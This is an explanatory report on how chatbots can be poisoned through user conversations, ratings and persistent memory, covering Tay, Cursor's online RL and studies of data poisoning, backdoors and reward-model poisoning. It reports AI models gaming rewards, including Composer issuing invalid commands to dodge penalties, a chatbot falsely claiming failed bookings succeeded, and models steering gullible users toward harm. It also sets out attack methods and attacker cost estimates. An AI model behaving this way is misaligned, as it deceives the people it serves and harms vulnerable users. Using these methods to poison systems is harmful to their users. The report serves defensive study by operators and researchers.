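# Controlling chatbots that learn from their users: poisoned conversations, persistent memory and the limits of later repair

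## How a conversation can change a chatbot's later answers

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known examples, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which produce an answer by predicting one small piece of text at a time. Each prediction depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and they are the same for every user. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has added.

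Developers set the weights in stages. OpenAI lists the stages as preparing training data, pre-training, post-training, and further evaluation and improvement after deployment. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model a general command of language, and post-training turns that model into an assistant.

Sending a message does not change the weights. If a user tells a chatbot something false, the claim sits in the context and affects the answers until the session ends. After that nothing of it remains in the model. User input outlasts the conversation only where the operator's system keeps it and uses it again, and there are three routes by which this happens:

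- fine-tuning on the text of conversations, fine-tuning being further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data;
- preference tuning, which makes responses that people rated well more likely and responses that they rated badly less likely;
- persistent memory, which is text that an assistant stores outside its weights and reads again in later sessions.

### One false sentence on every route

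If a user writes that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, when it actually boils at 100 °C, the chatbot may accept the wrong figure and use it to calculate a cooking time in the same session.

If the operator later fine-tunes on that conversation, the training program compares the model's predictions with the words that came next and adjusts the weights to make those words more probable. Trainers commonly score only the chatbot's side of the dialogue, so the false figure matters most where the chatbot repeated it. One such transcript among millions may have no measurable effect. But any effect reaches every user of the new model, including people who never saw the conversation.

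With preference tuning, the user does not have to write the sentence. If the chatbot happens to answer "90 °C" and the user presses the thumbs-up button, the operator's system records a good response. Many operators train a second model on such ratings to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. The rating does not record the user's reason for giving it. The user may have believed the figure, liked the friendly tone, or wanted to spread an error.

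Persistent memory can change a chatbot's later answers without changing the model's weights. The user asks the assistant to remember the figure "90 °C", or the assistant saves it unprompted, and software places the note in the context of a later conversation. OpenAI says its own memory feature may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. The model then processes the figure much as if the user had just typed it. The note doesn't affect other users unless they share the same memory store.

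| Where the sentence ends up | Who is affected | For how long | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current session only | The user in that conversation | Until the session ends | Starting a new conversation |
| Weights, through fine-tuning | Every user of the new model | Until the operator replaces or repairs the model; successors built on it may inherit the effect | Removing the transcript from future training data, and retraining or repairing the model |
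| Weights, through preference tuning | Every user of the new model | The same | Removing the rating, retraining any model that learned from it, and retraining or repairing the chatbot |
| Persistent memory | The account or group that shares the store | Until someone deletes or corrects the note | Deleting the note and every source from which the assistant could write it again |

The difference in the last column comes from where the information is stored. A memory note is text kept in one place, whereas training spreads the influence of the sentence about boiling water across many weights that also produce correct answers about cooking and chemistry.

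Operators therefore keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Replacing the deployed model with an earlier checkpoint is called a rollback, and it also discards every improvement made since that checkpoint. The alternative is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Exact unlearning retrains the model without that data, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to imitate the result of retraining. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. An evaluator can check the outcome with a relearning test, which briefly trains the model further to see whether the supposedly removed behaviour quickly returns.

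Someone can plant the false sentence on purpose, either in training data or in an assistant's memory. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. It can create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, the model might give the wrong boiling point only to people who mention a particular brand of kettle. Memory poisoning means causing an assistant to store a false fact or unwanted instruction that affects later sessions. The attacker need not be the user. A web page can contain an instruction to save the false figure, and if the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction to follow, the attack is called a prompt injection. Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the system behaves as the attacker wanted.

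### Tay, March 2016

People often cite Microsoft's Tay as the standard case of a chatbot that its users corrupted. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released it on 23 March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay posted on Twitter in the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*), and Ingram (2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*) called the project an experiment in real-time machine learning. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, the company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

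Some of that abuse involved no learning. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that users could write "repeat after me" to Tay and it would post whatever followed. Copying a sentence on request does not change the program. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but gave no technical description of it.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive posts of its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. The posts Tay generated are better evidence of learning than the ones it copied, but they are not conclusive. A chatbot can produce an offensive reply because earlier users changed its weights, because it stored their phrases and reused them, or because the person it was answering had just provoked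 it. The effect of that provocation would end with the session.

Microsoft never disclosed enough about Tay's design to tell these explanations apart. It did not explain whether messages from Twitter altered the weights during those hours, or whether "repeat after me" was a built-in command or something the system had learned. The repair is not much clearer. The News-Letter wrote that engineers had managed to "censor" Tay, which suggests a filter on its output more than the removal of anything it had learned. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally re-released the bot during testing on 30 March, and it posted about drugs. Tay shows that a group of hostile users can make a public chatbot say what they like within a day, but it is weak evidence that conversations poisoned a model's weights.

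### What the large services do with conversations

The large services of late 2026 mostly train in batches and then release a new model, so a hostile conversation has to pass through a data pipeline before it can affect the weights. Whether it enters that pipeline depends first on the user's settings. OpenAI trains by default on conversations from its personal plans, ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, but users can switch this off without losing their chat history, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Google may use chats to train its generative models while a setting named Keep activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic requires its users to choose whether to allow training. When Anthropic (2025) changed its consumer terms, existing users had until 8 October of that year to accept them and make this choice, and after that date they could not keep using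 Claude until they had chosen. Business customers are treated differently. OpenAI, for example, does not train by default on content from its business products or its API.

Opting out mostly affects future training. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. Anthropic also stops using previously stored chats in future training runs. But its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the data remains in models already trained and in training that has already started.

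OpenAI says it may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation if the user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training. Google's equivalent also takes in the user's chats from the last 24 hours. This makes exposure harder for an operator to estimate, because anyone who wants to influence the model can press the button. There are smaller exceptions to the opt-out too. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its restricted-access programme for security work, whatever the user's setting, and Google notes that Gemini's settings do not govern its use of chats to create anonymised data.

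How long the text survives varies a good deal:

- OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons.
- Anthropic also deletes within 30 days, but a user who allows training lets the company keep de-identified data for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (as of July 2026). Data attached to feedback stays for five years.
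- Google deletes activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

The memory features have separate settings. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected applications such as Gmail. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for personal plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended, but now saves topics during the chat as short files that the user can read and edit, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. This makes the memory easier to inspect, but a false note can affect the very next conversation, which leaves less time to catch it. Gemini generates what Google calls personalised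 insights from past chats and offers a summary that the user can correct.

Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it in ChatGPT or the current version of Claude, though it does in an older version of Claude's memory that some Enterprise accounts still use. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to clear the boiling-point note from ChatGPT must delete the saved memory, the chat, and any other copy in the summary, the archive, the file library or a connected application. The summary does not list everything the assistant may draw on, so a user cannot rely on it to find a planted note. Researchers have already planted such notes in commercial assistants. According to the same document, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats for training where a personal account permits it, so a saved memory could also affect the model's weights.

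### A model that changes several times a day

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, updates its model on a much shorter cycle. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains this model on which suggestions users accept and reject. In reinforcement learning (RL), a rule assigns a numerical reward to the result of each action the model takes, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. "Online" means that data from users of the current model is used directly to train the next one. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

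Jain gives a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. The training step follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

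∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ is the weights, s the state of the user's code, a the suggestion, π the probability that the model gives to that suggestion, R the reward, and J the average reward. For each suggestion, training finds the change in the weights that would make it more probable, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results over many users. A positive reward makes the suggestion more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

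In the simplified scheme, one acceptance balances three rejections (0.75 against 3 × 0.25), so dishonest users who accepted a bad suggestion on purpose could cancel out three times as many honest rejections. Jain reports no such attack, and Cursor's actual reward is more complicated.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from user interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests. It then deploys the new checkpoint if the model has not become noticeably worse.

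Cursor's model Composer twice learned bad habits without an attacker's involvement. In the first case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail, and training reinforced the habit. In the second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall.

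Ordinary users can also push a model the wrong way, for instance by rating agreeable answers above correct ones, which contributed to the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. This problem needs different controls from a deliberate attack. An operator can look for and remove the particular accounts, messages or ratings that an attacker uses to introduce a behaviour. When users rate answers sincerely, there are no malicious ratings to remove, because the fault lies in what the operator has chosen to count as success. Jackson and colleagues found the fall in Composer's editing by monitoring its behaviour, and they corrected it by changing the reward function.

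## Estimating how few conversations or ratings can change a trained model

An operator who trains on user data needs to estimate how much of that data an attacker would have to supply. The estimate can be a share of the data or a fixed count, and the two lead to different conclusions about large services. If an attack takes 1% of the data, someone who can supply only 200 rated replies poses little threat to a service that trains on a million. But if 200 are enough however much data there is, a service's size gives it no protection. Researchers have found evidence for both, partly because they attacked different stages of training.

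### What a user can do with prompts and ratings alone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what an ordinary user could do. Its attacker has no access to the training data or the operator's computers and can only write prompts and rate the model's replies. This limits what the attacker can teach the model. A chatbot will not normally describe an animal called a "wag" if its training data never mentioned one, and the attacker cannot reward an answer that never appears.

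The attacker gets round this by asking the model to choose at random between two sentences, one describing the wag as an African jungle animal and the other denying that the species exists. The attacker presses thumbs up if the model produces the false sentence and thumbs down if it produces the true one. In a stronger version, the attacker also adds a question that other people might later ask, such as what a wag is, so that training connects the false answer with that question as well as with the request for a random choice.

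Models often go along with this. GPT-5 produced the false sentence in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, in 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model that Hillel and colleagues used for most of their experiments, produced it in 68%, sometimes with other text around it. They did not train GPT-5 and used it only to check that a strong model would produce the sentence.

### How a rating changes the weights

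Hillel and colleagues tried two methods of preference tuning. Both compare the model in training with a frozen reference model, normally a copy saved before the tuning began. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the comparison is

r(x, y) = log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to the reply and π_ref the probability that the reference gives to it. If training has made the reply more probable, r is positive. If training has made it less probable, r is negative.

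Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single ratings, which is what a thumbs button supplies. It adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over all rated replies:

L_KTO = 1 − σ( f · β · [ r(x, y) − z ] )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have drifted from the reference overall. The loss falls when an upvoted reply becomes more probable or a downvoted reply becomes less probable.

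Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one *y_w* and a rejected one *y_l*:

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

Only the gap between the two replies matters here. Training can widen it by making the preferred reply more probable or the rejected one less probable.

The random choice helps the attacker because a reply of middling probability gives the strongest training signal per conversation. Hillel and colleagues explain this by saying that r is near zero for such replies, but r is zero for every reply at the start, when the model and its reference are identical. The difference lies in how much room the reply has to become more probable. Suppose the model gives the false reply with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*. The push that one upvote gives towards the false reply is then proportional to 1 − *p*.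 A reply that is already certain gets no push at all, since its probability cannot rise. A very rare reply would get a strong push, but the attacker hardly ever sees it, because it turns up in only a fraction *p* of conversations. The average push per conversation is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. Downvotes on the true reply follow the same formula. At the rates measured for the three models, between 43% and 68%, the attacker gets at least 87% of the maximum.

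### Strong results in multiple choice, weak ones in open answers

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, which has about seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples. They built 200 to imitate the attacker's conversations and took the other 1,800 from a public collection of ordinary preference data. To find the upper limit of what preference tuning could do, they first put false examples directly into the training data, as an insider could. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers, so preference tuning can evidently teach a model facts as well as a tone of voice.

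The attacker with only prompts and ratings did less well. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about the wag over the true one 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker had added the question. The model had two options to choose from, so random choice would give 50%. The 51% result therefore suggests that the model stopped favoring the claim that wags do not exist, but did not start favoring the claim that they do.

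False financial news, such as an invented stock market crash, worked better. The model chose the false headline about 81% of the time, up from 34%. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, a share of just under 1%, the model still chose it 73% of the time. They also taught the model to write code that connects to a server without checking its identity, which would let an attacker intercept the data. The model wrote this insecure code in 60% of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these experiments, so an operator who looked only at such scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

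Users mostly ask open questions, though, and the invented facts rarely appeared in answers to those. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack succeeded because the model could already write the code both ways and the attack only had to make one more likely, whereas the wag attack had to replace something the model had learned with something new. For an operator of a coding assistant, the 200 ratings behind the code result are therefore more worrying than the figures for the wag.

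The effect under DPO was also small, at 11% in multiple choice, measured against the untuned model, and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which overstates the similarity. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect from an attack meant to make models speak badly of AI whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the DPO pairs poisoned, the attack success rate was 30% for one model and 7% for another, even though both had learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. This may be because DPO rewards only the gap between two replies, so a model can rank the attacker's reply above the alternative and still be very unlikely to write it.

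DPO is not a defence against poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected replies in some of the DPO pairs to make a small Qwen model comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase. Swapping 2% of the pairs raised the attack success rate to 100%. Their attacker could edit the training data directly, which a user who can only rate replies cannot do.

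An operator cannot infer from any of this how a commercial chatbot would react. Hillel and colleagues contacted the major providers but tested no commercial system, and those systems may filter ratings or use them more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives one example of such caution in its account of training chatbots in commercial use. The developers found models that predict a thumbs up unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often skipped it when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. They now use the predicted ratings only as additional scores when they rank candidate replies. A poisoned rating can still affect that ranking, but it affects the weights less directly than in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

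### Two hundred and fifty documents

The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from pre-training, where the attacker publishes text on the web and waits for a developer to collect it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

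The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model. A rule that tolerated poisoning below one part in 100,000 would have allowed this attack, since the poisoned share was about one-sixth of that limit.

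Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what an operator does when training on conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate stayed about the same whether the data included 1,000 harmless examples or 100,000. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

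The figure of 250 documents comes from one simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more data. Their pre-training backdoors also did not survive later post-training (see the discussion of repair). *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a harder case, backdoors in models that act as agents by carrying out tasks with software tools. In one run, the poisoned text made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. If that share refers to tokens, the poisoned text contained 100 million, over 200 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. After all stages of training, the model carried out the planted behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on only 20% of the test cases. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single run, but the result suggests that planting an action takes more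 text than planting gibberish.

A model's opinions seem to shift gradually as the amount of poisoned data grows. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses posts in public discussions to try to make a model prefer one of two named entities. The smallest model tested, with 65 million weights, preferred the attacker's choice 55% of the time without any poisoning. This rose to 58% when the posts made up 0.001% of the training tokens, to 65% at 0.01% and to 74% at 0.1%. The number of poisoned posts and their share of the training data rose together, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. The results show no sign of a threshold below which poisoning has no effect.

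The number may also vary over the course of training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on both its size and how far training has progressed. "Near-constant" is a fair description of what Souly and colleagues measured, but it is less safe to assume that it holds in general.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

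Training processes examples in batches and averages the changes that they call for. Suppose the program goes through the data once with a batch size of *B*, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. One example then contributes *η*/*B* times its own push on the weights. If each of *n* poisoned examples pushes by an amount *g* in the attacker's direction, and the clean examples push neither towards it nor away from it, the total movement is

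η · n · g / B

The estimate does not depend on the number of clean examples, because ten times as much clean data means ten times as many training steps, most of which do not affect the planted behaviour. Hillel and colleagues explain their result with the diluted financial news in the same way, saying that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary feedback is about other things and does little to counteract them.

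The formula leaves out a lot. The pushes become weaker as the model learns, and further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues observed when they continued pre-training without poisoned text. Using larger batches for a larger data set, without raising the learning rate, also reduces the effect of each example.

Its most important assumption is that clean data is irrelevant to the planted behaviour. This is plausible for a trigger that nobody else uses or an animal that nobody else has heard of. It is much less plausible for the boiling point of water, because thousands of conversations about cooking contain the right figure and training on them counteracts the false one. In such cases, the attacker's share of the examples on that subject matters. Operators looking for a model's weak points should therefore check obscure subjects with few honest examples, such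 as a small company, a rare drug or a little-used programming library. Neither Hillel and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues varied the amount of contradicting data, so this conclusion follows from the arithmetic and has not been tested directly.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on them alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A new copy fine-tuned on the combined lists responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

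Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the first training set didn't show whether the hidden trait went with the name Michael or with the task of continuing a list of numbers, because every example had both. In training, the model tended to link the trait to the task. The added lists had the same task without the name or the trait, so only the name could explain the difference. The effect also appeared outside this odd setting. With 600 poisoned examples about old-fashioned bird names, the share of answers in nineteenth-century style rose from at most 10% to about 72% once they added 20,000 examples with modern names.

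This happened only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones and lacked the trigger. Unrelated examples weakened the effect. The number of poisoned examples also mattered. When a bird-name run used 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, with the same total amount of data, only about 8% of answers showed the old style. But an operator cannot assume that more clean data will always dilute an attack, or that a suspicious batch is harmless because a model trained on that batch alone behaves well.

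Most differences between user feedback and pre-training make an attack harder. Someone who writes a web page chooses every word, and pre-training makes those words more probable. A user who rates replies can only make what the model has already written more or less probable, and needs an account that the operator can limit or close. The operator also decides which ratings to use. But a set of ratings is far smaller than a pre-training corpus, and it is used late in training, so less training follows that might weaken its effect.

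### Ratings that first train a reward model

When developers use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies, a poisoned rating has to act through two stages of training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack by a paid annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. The attacker wants the chatbot to obey any harmful request containing that word.

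Corrupting the reward model took far fewer poisoned comparisons than corrupting the chatbot. Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion weights scored the safer reply higher in 73% of test conversations. Poisoning 0.5% of the training comparisons, or 212 of them, lowered this to about 43% when the secret word was present. The backdoor appeared in the chatbot's replies only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. This percentage was about the same for chatbots with 7 and 13 billion weights.

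The gap arises because the attacker cannot control what the chatbot writes in the second stage. The corrupted reward model can reward a harmful reply only after the chatbot has produced one, and a chatbot with some safety training seldom does. Hillel and colleagues' attacker faces the same difficulty and solves it with the random choice. In Rando and Tramèr's set-up, the chatbot also trained on the same prompts as the reward model, so more poisoned prompts gave it more chances to produce a harmful reply and be rewarded for it.

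Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. Their evidence is thin. They trained one chatbot for two passes over data with 3% poisoning, and its backdoor was weaker than that of a chatbot trained for one pass at 5%, even though it was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, and a model learns less from a repeated example than from a new one. They also kept the size of the data set fixed, so the number and share of poisoned examples always rose together. They did not run the experiment that would settle the matter for reward models, which is to keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while increasing the number of clean ones.

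Sanderson and colleagues poisoned supervised fine-tuning data, which trains the model on example answers, and preference data, which trains the reward model, separately and then together. Poisoning only the preference data had almost no effect, even at 5%. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data (2%) created a strong backdoor, but clean preference tuning then suppressed it almost entirely. When both kinds of data were poisoned, the backdoor survived. The poisoned fine-tuning presumably gives the chatbot some tendency to produce the harmful reply, which the corrupted reward model can then strengthen.

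The result from Sanderson and colleagues also casts some doubt on the 2023 figure of 5%, because Rando and Tramèr had poisoned the supervised stage as well. Rando and Tramèr say the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues could not make it work at the same rate with a clean supervised stage. This is a reason for operators to add up exposure across stages. One account may supply both conversations for fine-tuning and ratings for preference tuning, and testing each stage separately could miss their combined effect.

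According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), an earlier mathematical analysis showed that an attacker who adds new comparisons to a preference data set may need many of them to corrupt the training.

### From a count to a number of accounts

An operator can make a rough estimate from these results using four quantities: the number *n* of poisoned ratings that must enter the training data, the total number *D* of ratings in that data, the fraction *s* of submitted ratings that the operator selects for training, and the largest number *c* of ratings that it accepts from one account. The attacker's share of the training data is *n*/*D*. To reach that share, the attacker has to submit *n*/*s* ratings, which requires *n*/(*s* · *c*) accounts.

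Suppose a service trains on 1,000,000 ratings, selects one in ten of those submitted and accepts at most 20 from each account. With *n* = 200, the attacker's share is 0.02%. To get 200 ratings selected, the attacker must submit about 2,000, which takes 100 accounts. If the false reply comes up in 43% of attempts and the attacker rates only those replies, the attack takes about 4,650 conversations, or 47 per account, which one determined person could run with a script.

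The table applies the same assumptions to the different counts from Hillel and colleagues.

| Result in the experiment | Poisoned ratings in training | Share of 1,000,000 | Ratings submitted | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False financial news, chosen in 73% of multiple-choice questions | 100 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Insecure code, in 60% of open answers | 200 | 0.02% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Invented facts, in 16% of open answers | 5,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 2,500 |

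All of these figures assume that only the number of poisoned examples matters. If their share of the data matters instead, the attacker has to supply the same percentage as in the experiment. The insecure-code attack would then require 10% of the million ratings, or 100,000, and 50,000 accounts instead of 100. The true figure could lie anywhere between these estimates. Hillel and colleagues diluted their poisoned ratings to about 1%, and the table extrapolates to shares 50 or 100 times smaller. Souly and colleagues tested far smaller shares, but with web documents and a different kind of training. A cautious operator would assume that only the number matters, because the consequence of being wrong is some unnecessary screening.

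An operator controls some of the quantities in this estimate. Halving the number of ratings accepted from each account doubles the number of accounts the attacker needs, whereas doubling the size of the training set may change nothing. The limit on ratings has to cover a long enough period. If a service that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does, counted ratings separately for each training round, an attacker could submit the maximum number many times a week. Each new model also starts from the weights produced by the previous round. The selection rate is a less dependable safeguard. Random selection requires the attacker to submit a predictable number of extra ratings, but an operator that favours conversations with explicit feedback may select the attacker's conversations more often than other users'.

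### When a few sincere users are enough

A small group of users can change a model without meaning to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the new model talked to users again and learned from their ratings. In one setting, the users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

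When only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Much as with a rare trigger, the majority's ratings come from conversations with different cues, so they do little to correct what the model learns about the minority. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor that nobody planted, in which the trigger is a type of person. The model could recognise these users even without an explicit description of them as gullible, because it could pick up other differences.

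Adding conventional safety data made little difference to the harmful advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training mix. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some settings. But in a simulated booking service, the chatbot, which had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, began to talk customers out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users, because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered its harmful behavior.

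Williams and colleagues used language models as the users, with instructions that made some of them easy to win over, and ran no trial with real people. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. The experiment does show that a low average rate of ratings that reward bad advice offers little reassurance if those ratings come from a recognisable group. An operator would have to break the ratings down by type of user to see the problem.

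*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces this targeting when the model can see the user's type, and compares it with training in which the type is hidden. In theory, a model trained without seeing the type should learn a compromise between the different users' wishes. As the paper's title indicates, the chatbot becomes more willing to approve of everyone's conduct. This change is easier to notice in overall test results than harm to one user in fifty. An assistant with persistent memory is closer to the case where the type is visible, because it reads notes about its user before it answers.

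## Screening conversations and ratings before training

An operator has several chances to discard a user's thumbs-up rating before releasing a model trained on it. The earliest checks concern where the conversation came from and whether the operator needs it, and they don't require judging its content.

### Eligibility and origin

The operator starts by deciding which conversations may enter training. Users' privacy settings exclude some, and the operator can exclude more. It can train only on the chatbot's side of the dialogue, so that no outsider writes the text that the model learns to produce. It can also do without ratings wherever a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has to pass a test. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the form they describe, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a fixed rule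 scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. This uses no outside ratings that an attacker could corrupt. But the protection depends on who produces the answers. Another team poisoned a version of GRPO in which untrusted computers shared the work of generating them.

Strict eligibility rules make the operator discard whole kinds of data, including those for which ratings are most useful. A fixed rule can be used to check a sum, but not the quality of advice to a grieving person. The rules also fail to exclude any attacker who behaves like an eligible user.

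The next step is to record each example's account, its date, the version of the model that answered, and whether the user had allowed training or only pressed a feedback button. This record blocks nothing by itself, but the operator needs it to limit what one account contributes, notice that fifty new accounts rated the same subject in one night, or trace an attacker's other conversations after finding one. Removing identifying details, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with some data, protects users' privacy but can make such tracing harder. An operator can compromise by replacing the account name with a random code that stays the same across one account's examples, although the code will not reveal that one person runs several accounts.

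### Automated users who taught chatbots to be abusive

In an early study, *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) attacked chatbots that were periodically fine-tuned on recent conversations. The training used the users' messages as examples of good replies, because training on the chatbots' own messages would have reinforced their mistakes. An operator who accepted users' messages too freely would therefore let an attacker write text that the next version would learn.

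They tested two models that are tiny by today's standards, one built on BART, with 140 million weights, and Facebook's BlenderBot, with 400 million. Other chatbots played the ordinary users and automated attackers joined some of the conversations, so no people took part. The most effective attackers generally used a language model to write abuse that fit the conversation, which the chatbots learned more readily than stock insults.

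In the attack without a trigger, the automated user answers a polite message with abuse, so training links polite conversation with an abusive reply. The user then keeps sending abuse, so training also links abuse with more abuse. In the attack with a trigger, the user sends a harmless message containing a chosen word, then sends abuse after the chatbot responds. Training links that word with an abusive reply, while conversations without the word stay mostly normal.

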